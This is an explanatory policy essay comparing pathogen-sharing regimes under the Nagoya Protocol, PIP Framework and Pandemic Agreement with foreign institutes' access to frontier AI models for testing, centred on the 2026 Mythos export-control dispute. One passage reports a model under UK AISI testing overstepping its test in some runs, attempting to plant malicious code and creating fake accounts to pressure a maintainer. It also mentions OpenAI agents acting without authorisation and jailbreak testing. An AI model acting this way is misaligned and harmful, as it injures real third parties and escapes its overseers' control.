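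The PIP Framework looks like such an instrument, and several jurisdictions treat it as one. But Geng and Yu report that the protocol's members have not agreed on how to recognise these instruments. A laboratory in one country might therefore be able to send an H5N1 virus abroad on WHO's terms, while a laboratory in another might need separate permission. The exception does not apply to seasonal flu viruses, because the PIP Framework does not cover them.

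### Why critics think it suits pathogens badly

A company that waits six months for permission to collect a plant can usually still find the same plant, but flu viruses keep changing and vaccine makers work to a fixed timetable. WHO recommends vaccine strains for the northern winter at the end of February, and the first American doses are due in August. A virus that reaches WHO's laboratories in March is too late to influence that recommendation.

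Rockman and Laurie (2025), in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations*, estimate that postponing the February decision on vaccine strains by four weeks would cut production time from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17. The loss is greater than four weeks because laboratories normally prepare likely strains before the decision, and would have to start that work afterwards if a new strain emerged late. Both authors work for the vaccine maker Seqirus. The delays they describe in supplying vaccine viruses had technical causes, such as a strain that grew poorly, but a legal delay would take up the same production time.

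Scientists also need to compare viruses from many places, and under the protocol they may need a separate agreement for each. If a study needs samples from ten countries, and each negotiation independently has a 10% chance of running late, the chance that all ten finish on time is about 35%.

Delayed access is a problem for makers of foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock, because they have to screen many viruses to find a good match. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* cites a manufacturer's claim that, to its knowledge, no drug company had completed the consent and contract process for these viruses in countries that had begun applying access rules, despite repeated attempts. The claim is hard to check because manufacturers often keep the source of their strains confidential.

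Another criticism concerns who gets the benefits. Thomas Cueni, then head of the drug industry's international federation, IFPMA, said that after COVID-19 had cost the world trillions of dollars, it would be absurd to reward the country where the virus emerged. He accepted that vaccines and treatments should reach people more fairly next time, but wanted companies and governments to share them with the whole world. The PIP Framework already does something similar by pooling benefits.

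The two sides also have to negotiate before they know what a sample is worth, because nobody can tell whether a virus is the start of a pandemic or of no interest until a laboratory has examined it. A cautious government might therefore hold out for terms that only a very dangerous virus would justify.

### Documented delays

The best evidence comes from a WHO survey of laboratories that share flu viruses, summarised in *实施《名古屋议定书》对公共卫生的影响* (2021), the Chinese text of the director-general's report on how the Nagoya Protocol affects public health. Over the previous two years, new access laws had slowed shipments from some countries to WHO's specialist laboratories. These delays took six to nine months to resolve, or were still unresolved in December 2019. In most cases, the national influenza centre and the WHO laboratory had to negotiate a contract at length. A virus held up for nine months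 would miss at least one of WHO's two yearly decisions on vaccine strains.

WHO had already described two recent cases in December 2018, without naming the countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO board sceptical on changes to flu framework sends issue to WHA*. In one, a country had added requirements for sharing seasonal flu viruses when it implemented the Nagoya Protocol. GISAID, which runs a large database of virus sequences, reported in its *Report on the Public Health Implications of Nagoya Protocol* (2019) that there were delays in late 2018 at influenza centres in Southeast Asia and South America that had long shared on time.

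Some of those centres missed the meeting to choose the seasonal vaccine strains, according to *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* (Katee and Tiambo, 2021), which draws partly on GISAID's statement. Katee and Tiambo, who work at a livestock research institute in Nairobi, also describe two delays in Europe. For three months, French rules kept WHO's laboratories from shipping manufacturers a virus for vaccine production. In Switzerland, manufacturers waited three weeks to use a recommended virus because nobody was sure how to obtain consent, who counted as the user or whether the law covered seasonal flu.

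A broader WHO survey covered all human pathogens but is much weaker evidence. It received 3,251 replies, of which only 118 were complete, partly because COVID-19 began spreading while the survey was open. Respondents complained of long negotiations and layers of official approval. They also mentioned customs clearance, language barriers and a shortage of couriers able to carry dangerous samples, so some delays would have occurred even if nobody had asked for benefits.

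The most sweeping claims come from research that the drug industry paid for. Covington's *Study on Global Disease Surveillance and Pathogen Sharing* (2023) found that access laws had blocked or delayed samples of eight viruses, including those that cause Zika, Ebola, mpox and COVID-19. The drug industry group IFPMA requested and financed the study but had no access to the interview data and no role in the analysis, according to Covington's *New report shows that politicization of sharing pathogens undermines global health security* (2023).

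*Pathogen Sharing* (Fletcher, 2023) reports examples that Bart Van Vooren, the law firm partner who led the work, gave at an IFPMA event. At least five interviewees had struggled to get Zika samples from Brazil, so they could not check whether diagnostic tests worked on the local strain. During an mpox outbreak, a European biobank could not share a sample because a national authority never answered a permit request. Van Vooren said that scientists often avoid countries with access laws and wait for an infected traveller to bring the virus to a country without such laws. In those cases, the country with the law loses both the benefits and any influence over how others use the virus.

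The interviews were confidential, so outsiders cannot check these stories. For flu, WHO's survey supports the main point that access laws have caused long delays. Neither WHO nor Covington shows what share of samples arrived late, or how many people fell ill because a vaccine was a poorer match.

### How much national rules differ

Geng and Yu reviewed the laws of all 193 UN member states and found 93 with rules that cover pathogens. They found no such rules in 88 others, nine had access laws that exclude pathogens, and three were unclear. The table shows what the 93 sets of rules require.

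| Region | Countries with rules covering pathogens | A condition before access | Prior consent | A contract | Benefit-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 22 of 54 | 22 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Americas | 20 of 35 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Asia | 18 of 47 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Europe | 29 of 43 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Oceania | 4 of 14 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 93 of 193 | 75 | 61 | 56 | 55 |

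A laboratory collecting samples from several continents could therefore need a permit in one country, a permit and a contract in another, and neither in a third. The rules include sequence data in 21 countries, exclude it in 29, may include it in five and do not mention it in 38. Most of the countries that exclude it are European, while ten of the 22 African countries include it.

These figures cover only what the laws require, and a country with strict rules might still approve requests faster than one with lenient rules. However, Van Vooren said that only 12 of the 92 countries with access laws in Covington's study had an exception for public health emergencies.

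### Whether the price or the procedure is to blame

Supporters of benefit-sharing can reasonably attribute many of these delays to unclear laws and separate negotiations. WHO reported that new laws had left influenza centres and government offices uncertain about what they had to do. Respondents to its broader survey generally thought that transfers went well under the PIP Framework, or when laboratories took the time to learn and follow national law. In Switzerland, confusion over the rules caused the three-week delay, and there appears to have been no bargaining over benefits.

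*The public health implications of implementation of the Nagoya Protocol* (2021), by the People's Health Movement, says that the reported flu delays concerned seasonal viruses. The campaign group, which supports the protocol, says that nobody had identified delays to pandemic flu viruses, and attributes this to the PIP Framework, which covered them. Companies that receive those viruses owe vaccines or other benefits, so if that obligation alone caused delays, pandemic viruses should have been late too.

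That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Countries send far fewer pandemic-type viruses than seasonal ones, which leaves fewer chances to notice a delay. Some countries also fail to share pandemic-type viruses at all, though WHO's figures do not include the reasons.

Free sharing does not guarantee access either, since it provoked Indonesia's refusal in 2006. Katee and Tiambo also cite China's unexplained refusal in 2018 to share H7N9 bird flu samples with the United States and Britain. A country may even suffer for sharing. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in late 2021 and published its genetic sequence, other countries imposed travel restrictions on it.

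Countries can share samples quickly when they want to, as they did during COVID-19. Between 28 January and 11 June 2020, WHO's reference laboratories received 100 shipments of samples from 61 countries. The laboratories had agreed to treat the material as the sending country's confidential property and to pass it on only under clear criteria, so each country did not have to negotiate these protections itself. Cueni thought access laws had caused little trouble because everyone put public health first. He feared governments might be less willing to do so again, after many poorer countries had to wait for vaccines.

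Ready-made terms have helped in other outbreaks too. An international health security group drew up a voluntary contract for sharing non-flu samples in emergencies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to send live Zika virus to Germany's Robert Koch Institute. Such contracts let scientists begin with wording that their lawyers have already seen, although some obstacles remain.

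### Sending the sample before settling the contract

The PIP Framework caused a delay of its own, because a company had to sign an agreement with WHO before it could receive a virus. WHO avoids this delay with the shipment notice that Morich and colleagues describe.

If a vaccine maker without a contract asks a WHO laboratory for a new bird flu virus, the laboratory can ship it once the company accepts that it will owe benefits. The company can then start work on a vaccine while it and WHO settle the details, such as how many doses it will donate.

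Under the notice, the two sides in effect have to settle only whether the company owes something before the virus leaves. They can settle the amount later. This works partly because the framework already has a menu of benefits, which limits what they can argue about.

WHO gives up some bargaining power in return for speed. Once the company has the virus, it has less reason to hurry and may hold out for a smaller donation. The notice also applies only to companies and others outside WHO's flu network. It could not have prevented the long delays found in the flu survey, because national laws held up samples before they reached WHO's laboratories.

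### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It would extend multilateral benefit-sharing beyond flu through a new Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Article 12 puts the rapid sharing of pathogens and the fair sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Countries are also expected to review their national access laws so that conflicting rules do not apply once the system is running. This could remove some of the differences in the table above.

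The negotiators left the system's details to an annex, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, so the dispute over pathogens is delaying the rest of the agreement too. This helps countries that want firm benefits, because richer countries cannot bring the agreement into force first and leave benefits for later.

Morich and colleagues report that the talks began slowly. In August 2025 countries submitted 17 proposals reflecting the views of about 100 governments. The six officials steering the talks produced a seven-page draft in October. Over the next two meetings, delegations put back wording they thought the officials had left out, and the draft grew to 37 pages. By the end of the year, delegations had found common ground on little more than who would oversee the system and the creation of an advisory group.

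About 100 low- and middle-income countries want mandatory benefits, including guaranteed access to vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. They also want technology transfer so that they can make more of these products themselves. They would accept rapid sharing in return, but after COVID-19 they do not trust voluntary promises.

High-income countries want scientists and companies to have open access to sequence data. They tend to prefer flexible commitments because they fear that rigid obligations would discourage companies from investing in products for pandemics, or scientists from working together. Geng and Yu caution that not all the disagreements are between rich and poor countries.

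The negotiators missed their deadline of May 2026, and in July they were discussing two practical models. Under Africa's federated model, countries would keep their samples and data in national or regional databases, called nodes. A scientist would register once and send a query to the node, which would run the analysis and return only the results. Nobody could download the raw sequences, even in an emergency. Manufacturers would also sign a contract with WHO for the 20% share of products that African governments want, according to *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026).

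The EU and others have objected that centralised systems could slow access. The African proposal, *The Federated Model*, replies that a European genomic data project already runs similar queries across 22 countries and returns results in about 5 to 30 minutes. This answers only part of the objection, because the figure covers only the time a query takes to run. It does not show how long a node might take to approve a user, or what would happen if a government took its node offline during a dispute.

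Under the EU's hybrid model, scientists could keep sharing sequences on several platforms, as they do now. Samples would go through a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. Users would have binding obligations that vary with the type of user and whether there is an international emergency. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries' interests, objects that the model would let some samples move without benefit-sharing conditions and let people use some databases anonymously. Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention thinks a hybrid system best reflects how scientists work, provided that benefit-sharing is enforceable and users can trace the data.

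Another group, Knowledge Ecology International, proposes that access to pathogens no longer depend on sharing benefits. Governments would instead require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product to show that it has a binding agreement with WHO on access to the product. A company could not avoid this requirement by getting the pathogen elsewhere, and scientists would not have to wait for companies to sign before getting access to pathogens.

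*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, reports that the negotiators made some progress in September. They broadly agreed that a country that finds a dangerous pathogen should assess the risk, notify WHO, and make samples and sequence data available with an identifier attached. They did not agree on whether countries would be legally required to do this. Many developed countries want notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find a new virus in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate danger to people.

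The two sides also disagree about when benefits should start. Some developed countries wanted early access to pathogens that might cause an international emergency smaller than a pandemic, but would not commit to sharing products at that stage. A delegate from a developing country told the Third World Network that countries like theirs could not accept a duty to share pathogens early unless benefits also came early.

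After another two weeks of talks in November, countries again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they succeed, the annex will have taken two years to write. A shared contract can save laboratories from negotiating over every sample, but countries may take years to agree on it.

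### When testers have only a few weeks

AI testers have much less time to spare than vaccine makers. If an institute gets 20 business days with a model before release, a three-week argument like the one in Switzerland would leave it one week for testing. Even a one-week argument would leave too little time to design new tests, by Charnock and colleagues' estimate.

If access to a model were delayed by six to nine months, as access to some flu viruses has been, countries could not test the model before its release unless the developer postponed it. By the end of the delay, criminals might also have an open-weight model that is about as capable at hacking.

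The contract sketched earlier would extend the 20 days by any time lost to a dispute. That helps only if the developer agrees to delay its release, which could cost it sales and let a rival get ahead. It would be better to settle most of the terms before there is a particular model to argue about. These terms include who may test, what level of access they get, how they protect it and which benefits each side can choose from.

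The Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of trying to settle too much at once. Developers and institutes could begin with an agreement that covers a few risks and modest benefits, such as fault reports from the institute and staff training from the developer. They could leave harder questions, such as a share of revenue, for a later agreement. In the PABS talks, some developed and developing countries have likewise suggested starting with a narrow list of pathogens.

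A version of the shipment notice could deal with any terms still in dispute. For example, Kenya's institute and an American developer might accept the access and security terms but disagree about how much training the developer will provide. The test would still start on the agreed day, and they would have 60 days to settle the amount. If they failed, the contract's default would apply, such as training for two people. Only a security problem, such as a suspected leak, would stop the test.

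The default matters because testers cannot give back what they have learned. A flu company that rejects its obligations can cancel its request before the virus arrives, but an institute that has tested a model for three weeks already has its results. The side that provides the model therefore needs to know, before the test begins, the minimum it will receive. For instance, an Indian company that expected computing power from Britain could insist on a minimum amount, secured by a deposit, and leave only the rest to negotiation.

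Testing can also begin sooner if the developer has less to hand over. In the African proposal, scientists send their analysis to the data and get back only the results. AI testers can already do something similar by running tests on the developer's servers, so the two sides do not need to negotiate a transfer of the model's weights. But the developer still controls the connection, just as a government would control its node in the African proposal, so the contract should set a start date for access.

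Knowledge Ecology International's idea would remove bargaining over benefits from the testing period. A developer would owe benefits because it sold its model in the participating countries, whether or not their institutes had tested it. Like the EU's legal duty to open models for testing, this would work only where developers wanted to keep selling.

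## Whether a promise of access survives a government's veto

A developer can promise a foreign institute access from a certain date, but the developer's government can still stop the test. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, then lifted the ban after 18 days. The ban was part of a dispute that began in April over access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models.

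The dispute affected both safety testers, such as UK AISI, and cyber defenders. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, belongs mostly with the defenders, because Anthropic allowed it to use Mythos only for defence.

The models' names can also be confusing. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 followed in June, September and November. Each numbered Mythos has a counterpart called Fable, the same model with stronger safeguards, meant for ordinary customers.

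| 2026 | Safety testing | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AISI tests Mythos Preview | Anthropic's chosen partners use Mythos Preview, but EU bodies cannot |
| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The same ban applies, but some early users keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | The ban on foreigners continues | Selected American organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 30 June to 1 July | The US lifts the ban | Fable 5 returns worldwide, but Mythos 5 stays with approved American organisations |
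| July | UK AISI tests Mythos 5 | ENISA is still waiting for Mythos 5 |
| September | UK AISI has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | ENISA gets Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing | Organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 |

### Britain in, Brussels out

UK AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute later tested a newer version of the preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*… reports that this version also solved a simulation of an industrial control system that no model had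 solved before.

Organisations elsewhere in Europe had no early access, according to CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a European Commission spokesperson then said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

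At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would use Mythos securely, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The American government intervened before they reached an agreement.

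### The order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it said it was deploying Mythos 5 to cyber defenders "in collaboration with the US government". Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar everyone except American nationals from both models.

The ban was based on nationality rather than location. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that it covered foreign employees of American companies as well as cyber defenders in partner countries. The next day, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

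The government's stated concern was a jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic complied but suggested that the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A narrow jailbreak gets past the safeguards for a few kinds of request, while a universal one works for many harmful tasks and is much more dangerous.

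A ban on foreigners does not fit this concern well. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and UK AISI is one of the bodies best able to find more jailbreaks. The ban makes more sense if the government was mainly worried about foreign rivals. Chatham House thinks worry about China's access to the best models is one of several competing motives behind American policy.

*Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some defenders kept access to an older model, Mythos Preview, and names two companies, Dragos and Cisco. It also reports that ENISA was cut off. ENISA was still negotiating terms, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than access it already had.

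Anthropic got the controls lifted partly by making concessions to its own government. ITPro reports that it tightened its safeguards and expanded the government's early access to its models. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

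Anthropic had therefore traded access for permission, as in a benefit-sharing bargain, except that the access went to the American government. The episode suggests that the government will negotiate over a veto when the other side has something the government wants.

Even a short ban can leave too little time for a test. Suppose a foreign institute had been due to test a model for 20 business days from Monday 15 June. It would have lost the first 12 to the ban, leaving eight business days if the developer had kept to its release date. Charnock and colleagues consider even three weeks too short for designing new tests.

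Chatham House criticises the US government's approach as volatile. It argues that restrictions on models will not fully stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. Shutting out foreign institutes and allies also leaves the country with less evidence and fewer trusted partners in a shared emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI.

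A government might reasonably reply that it sometimes has to act before it has all the evidence, and that it lifted the ban once Anthropic had improved the safeguards. This is a fair defence of a temporary pause for everyone, but a less convincing reason to let American organisations back in first, since Chatham House argues that a cyberattack can hurt several countries at once.

### What came back, and to whom

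Wider access lagged behind the lifting of the ban. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after 30 June. Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners.

UK AISI had the model by July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model's actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. These actions included the attempt to plant malicious code described earlier. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that the model also created fake accounts to press a software maintainer into accepting the code. The institute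 published its first report on 4 August.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given it to UK AISI before the release, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to the newspaper, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

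Outsiders did test the new model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the tests it ran before release, credits METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Another government could read these results, but Anthropic had chosen the testers and published the account of their findings.

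Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, UK AISI could query the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, but only with the safeguards on.

The American government may have asked Anthropic to withhold the model, or the company may have decided to do so itself. A general American ban on British testing seems unlikely, because UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. The British government pointed to this test when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, and said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

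ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not version 5.1. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the access on 10 September. ENISA had waited five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, but it got GPT-6 Astra only about a week after release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

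The Commission's new powers under the AI Act had taken effect in August, but the Commission has not said whether they helped. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was using.

UK AISI seems to have had access again in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's system card for the new models, lists a section on the institute's testing. System cards mostly cover tests done before release, so the institute probably had access before customers did. The September decision looks more like an exception than a permanent break, though a single later test is weak evidence of a stable arrangement.

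### A voluntary framework that may work like a licence

While restricting Anthropic's models, the American government was also building a more regular review system. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before general release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, before lobbying. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws.

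The order states that it does not create any mandatory licence or approval. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that the government would need authority from an existing or new act of Congress to create one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so without it. But ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market without a new law from Congress.

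OpenAI's next release went differently. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to start that way. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step created one. But he argues that the government now influences who gets a powerful model early and when the public can have it, and that any company thinking of refusing a request has seen what happened to Anthropic. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

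Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were fighting in court. Without published rules, the government could delay one company's model and favour its competitor's, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so for security or because of a grudge.

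Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, similarly complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve, according to PYMNTS. He said officials were unprepared because they had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts they would need.

Conner's argument is strongest for June and July, when two leading developers released models on terms the government had set or requested. But two cases are not enough to show that every new model needs approval, and the law did not strictly require OpenAI to agree to the government's request.

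An informal approval system could be worse for a foreign institute than a formal licence. A licensing law would normally set out criteria, and lawmakers could exempt safety testers from allied countries. Under an unpublished framework, neither the institute nor the developer can be sure what the rules allow. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer could sign a testing agreement with Britain that it was not free to carry out.

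### What expertise earned Britain

UK AISI has no formal benefit-sharing agreement like those the WHO has with vaccine makers, but its technical skill seems to have worked as a benefit. Developers gave Britain early access in return for free tests by specialists. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

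The July incident shows how useful and awkward such a tester can be. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, one of which UK AISI had published four weeks earlier. In October the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on the same day, so they were still cooperating after the dispute over version 5.1.

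Besides skill, Britain's access may reflect its close alliance with the United States and its institute's years of contact with the companies. ENISA also got GPT-6 Astra quickly without the same record of testing frontier models, but it received the model after release, while UK AISI had it beforehand. Expertise may matter most for access before release, when a developer still has time to fix whatever the tester finds.

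This exchange failed in two ways. In June, UK AISI's usefulness to Anthropic did not protect its access, because the American government made the decision and the ban had no exception for testers. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld a model even though the institute had tested its predecessor a few weeks before. No written commitment required the company to explain why.

No public evidence supports the suspicion, which the timing may raise, that Anthropic was punishing UK AISI for its August report, which embarrassed them both. The institute's part in testing Mythos 5.2 counts against it. Anthropic might also have worried about the institute's security after a test in which nobody was actively monitoring the agent. OpenAI's agents had also taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests, yet OpenAI still gave the institute its next model.

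Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects British access to shrink further. He called the reported exclusion "just the start of what is to come" and said that a British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". He thinks Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, better testing alone would not reassure the American government and might make the network seem more threatening.

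Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, suggesting that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". There is no sign that this influenced Anthropic, but it shows how a government could attach an unrelated demand to access for testing, as the American health agreements did with samples and aid.

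Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the opposite lesson, that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation had "no teeth" and governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law requiring access might have helped in September if Anthropic made the decision alone. It could not have settled the June dispute, because a company that complied would have broken the American ban. The company would probably have withdrawn its model from Britain instead.

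### Making the host government a party

An access agreement can survive a government's veto only if that government is a party to it, along with the developer and the countries whose institutes want to test the model. A contract between just the developer and those countries can set the level of access and each side's obligations, but it cannot authorise the developer to break its own country's export rules. Penalising the developer, for example by making it forfeit a deposit, would not restore access either.

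The American government could instead make its own commitments. These terms are illustrative:

- It would name the foreign institutes that may test, so that a general ban on foreigners did not cover them.
- It could suspend an institute at once, but only for listed reasons, such as evidence of a leak.
- A suspension would end after five business days unless the government renewed it and explained why to cleared officials from the institute's country.
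- During a suspension, American testers would run the institute's questions and pass on the results.

The last term would have been especially useful in June. Once the selected organisations had the model back, American staff could have run the British tests and, if the government had allowed them to share the findings, given the institute some results before the ban ended. Sending British testers to California would not have got round the ban, because it applied to foreigners wherever they were.

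Any government is likely to insist on an emergency exception, but the agreement could make it harder to use carelessly. If officials had to name the danger and decide again after five days, they could not leave a ban in place just because nobody had reviewed it.

The United States might accept such terms only from a few allies. Chatham House says the Trump administration prefers agreements with individual countries to multilateral decision-making. Leaders at the G7, a group of large rich democracies, have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Britain could join it far more easily than Kenya. The scheme would only formalize a small group of allies unless it had a published entry standard open to any country, which could help it grow into something closer to the PIP Framework.

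A president can also withdraw a predecessor's promise, but legislation would be harder to reverse. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Congress could protect testing by named foreign institutes in the same law, although Conner does not propose this.

Even a signed agreement would work only if the host government stood to lose something by breaking it. Suppose other countries provide the United States with benefits worth 4 units a year, and would stop for three years if it shut out their testers without a listed reason. The United States would then lose 12 units by breaking the agreement. If it expected to gain 5 units from a veto, perhaps by putting pressure on a developer it disliked, it would do better to keep the agreement. But if it believed that foreign testing created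 a security risk as bad as losing 40 units, it would break the agreement anyway.

A bargain therefore protects better against a political veto than against one based on a sincere fear of theft or attack. Only tighter security at the institutes is likely to ease that fear.

Institutes can also limit what they lose to a veto. They can run the most important tests first, so that a suspension in the third week does less damage. Some companies kept Mythos Preview in June, so an agreement could also state that a new restriction does not automatically end access to older models. Working with several developers also helps. UK AISI reportedly missed Mythos 5.1 in September, but it had GPT-6 Astra to test.
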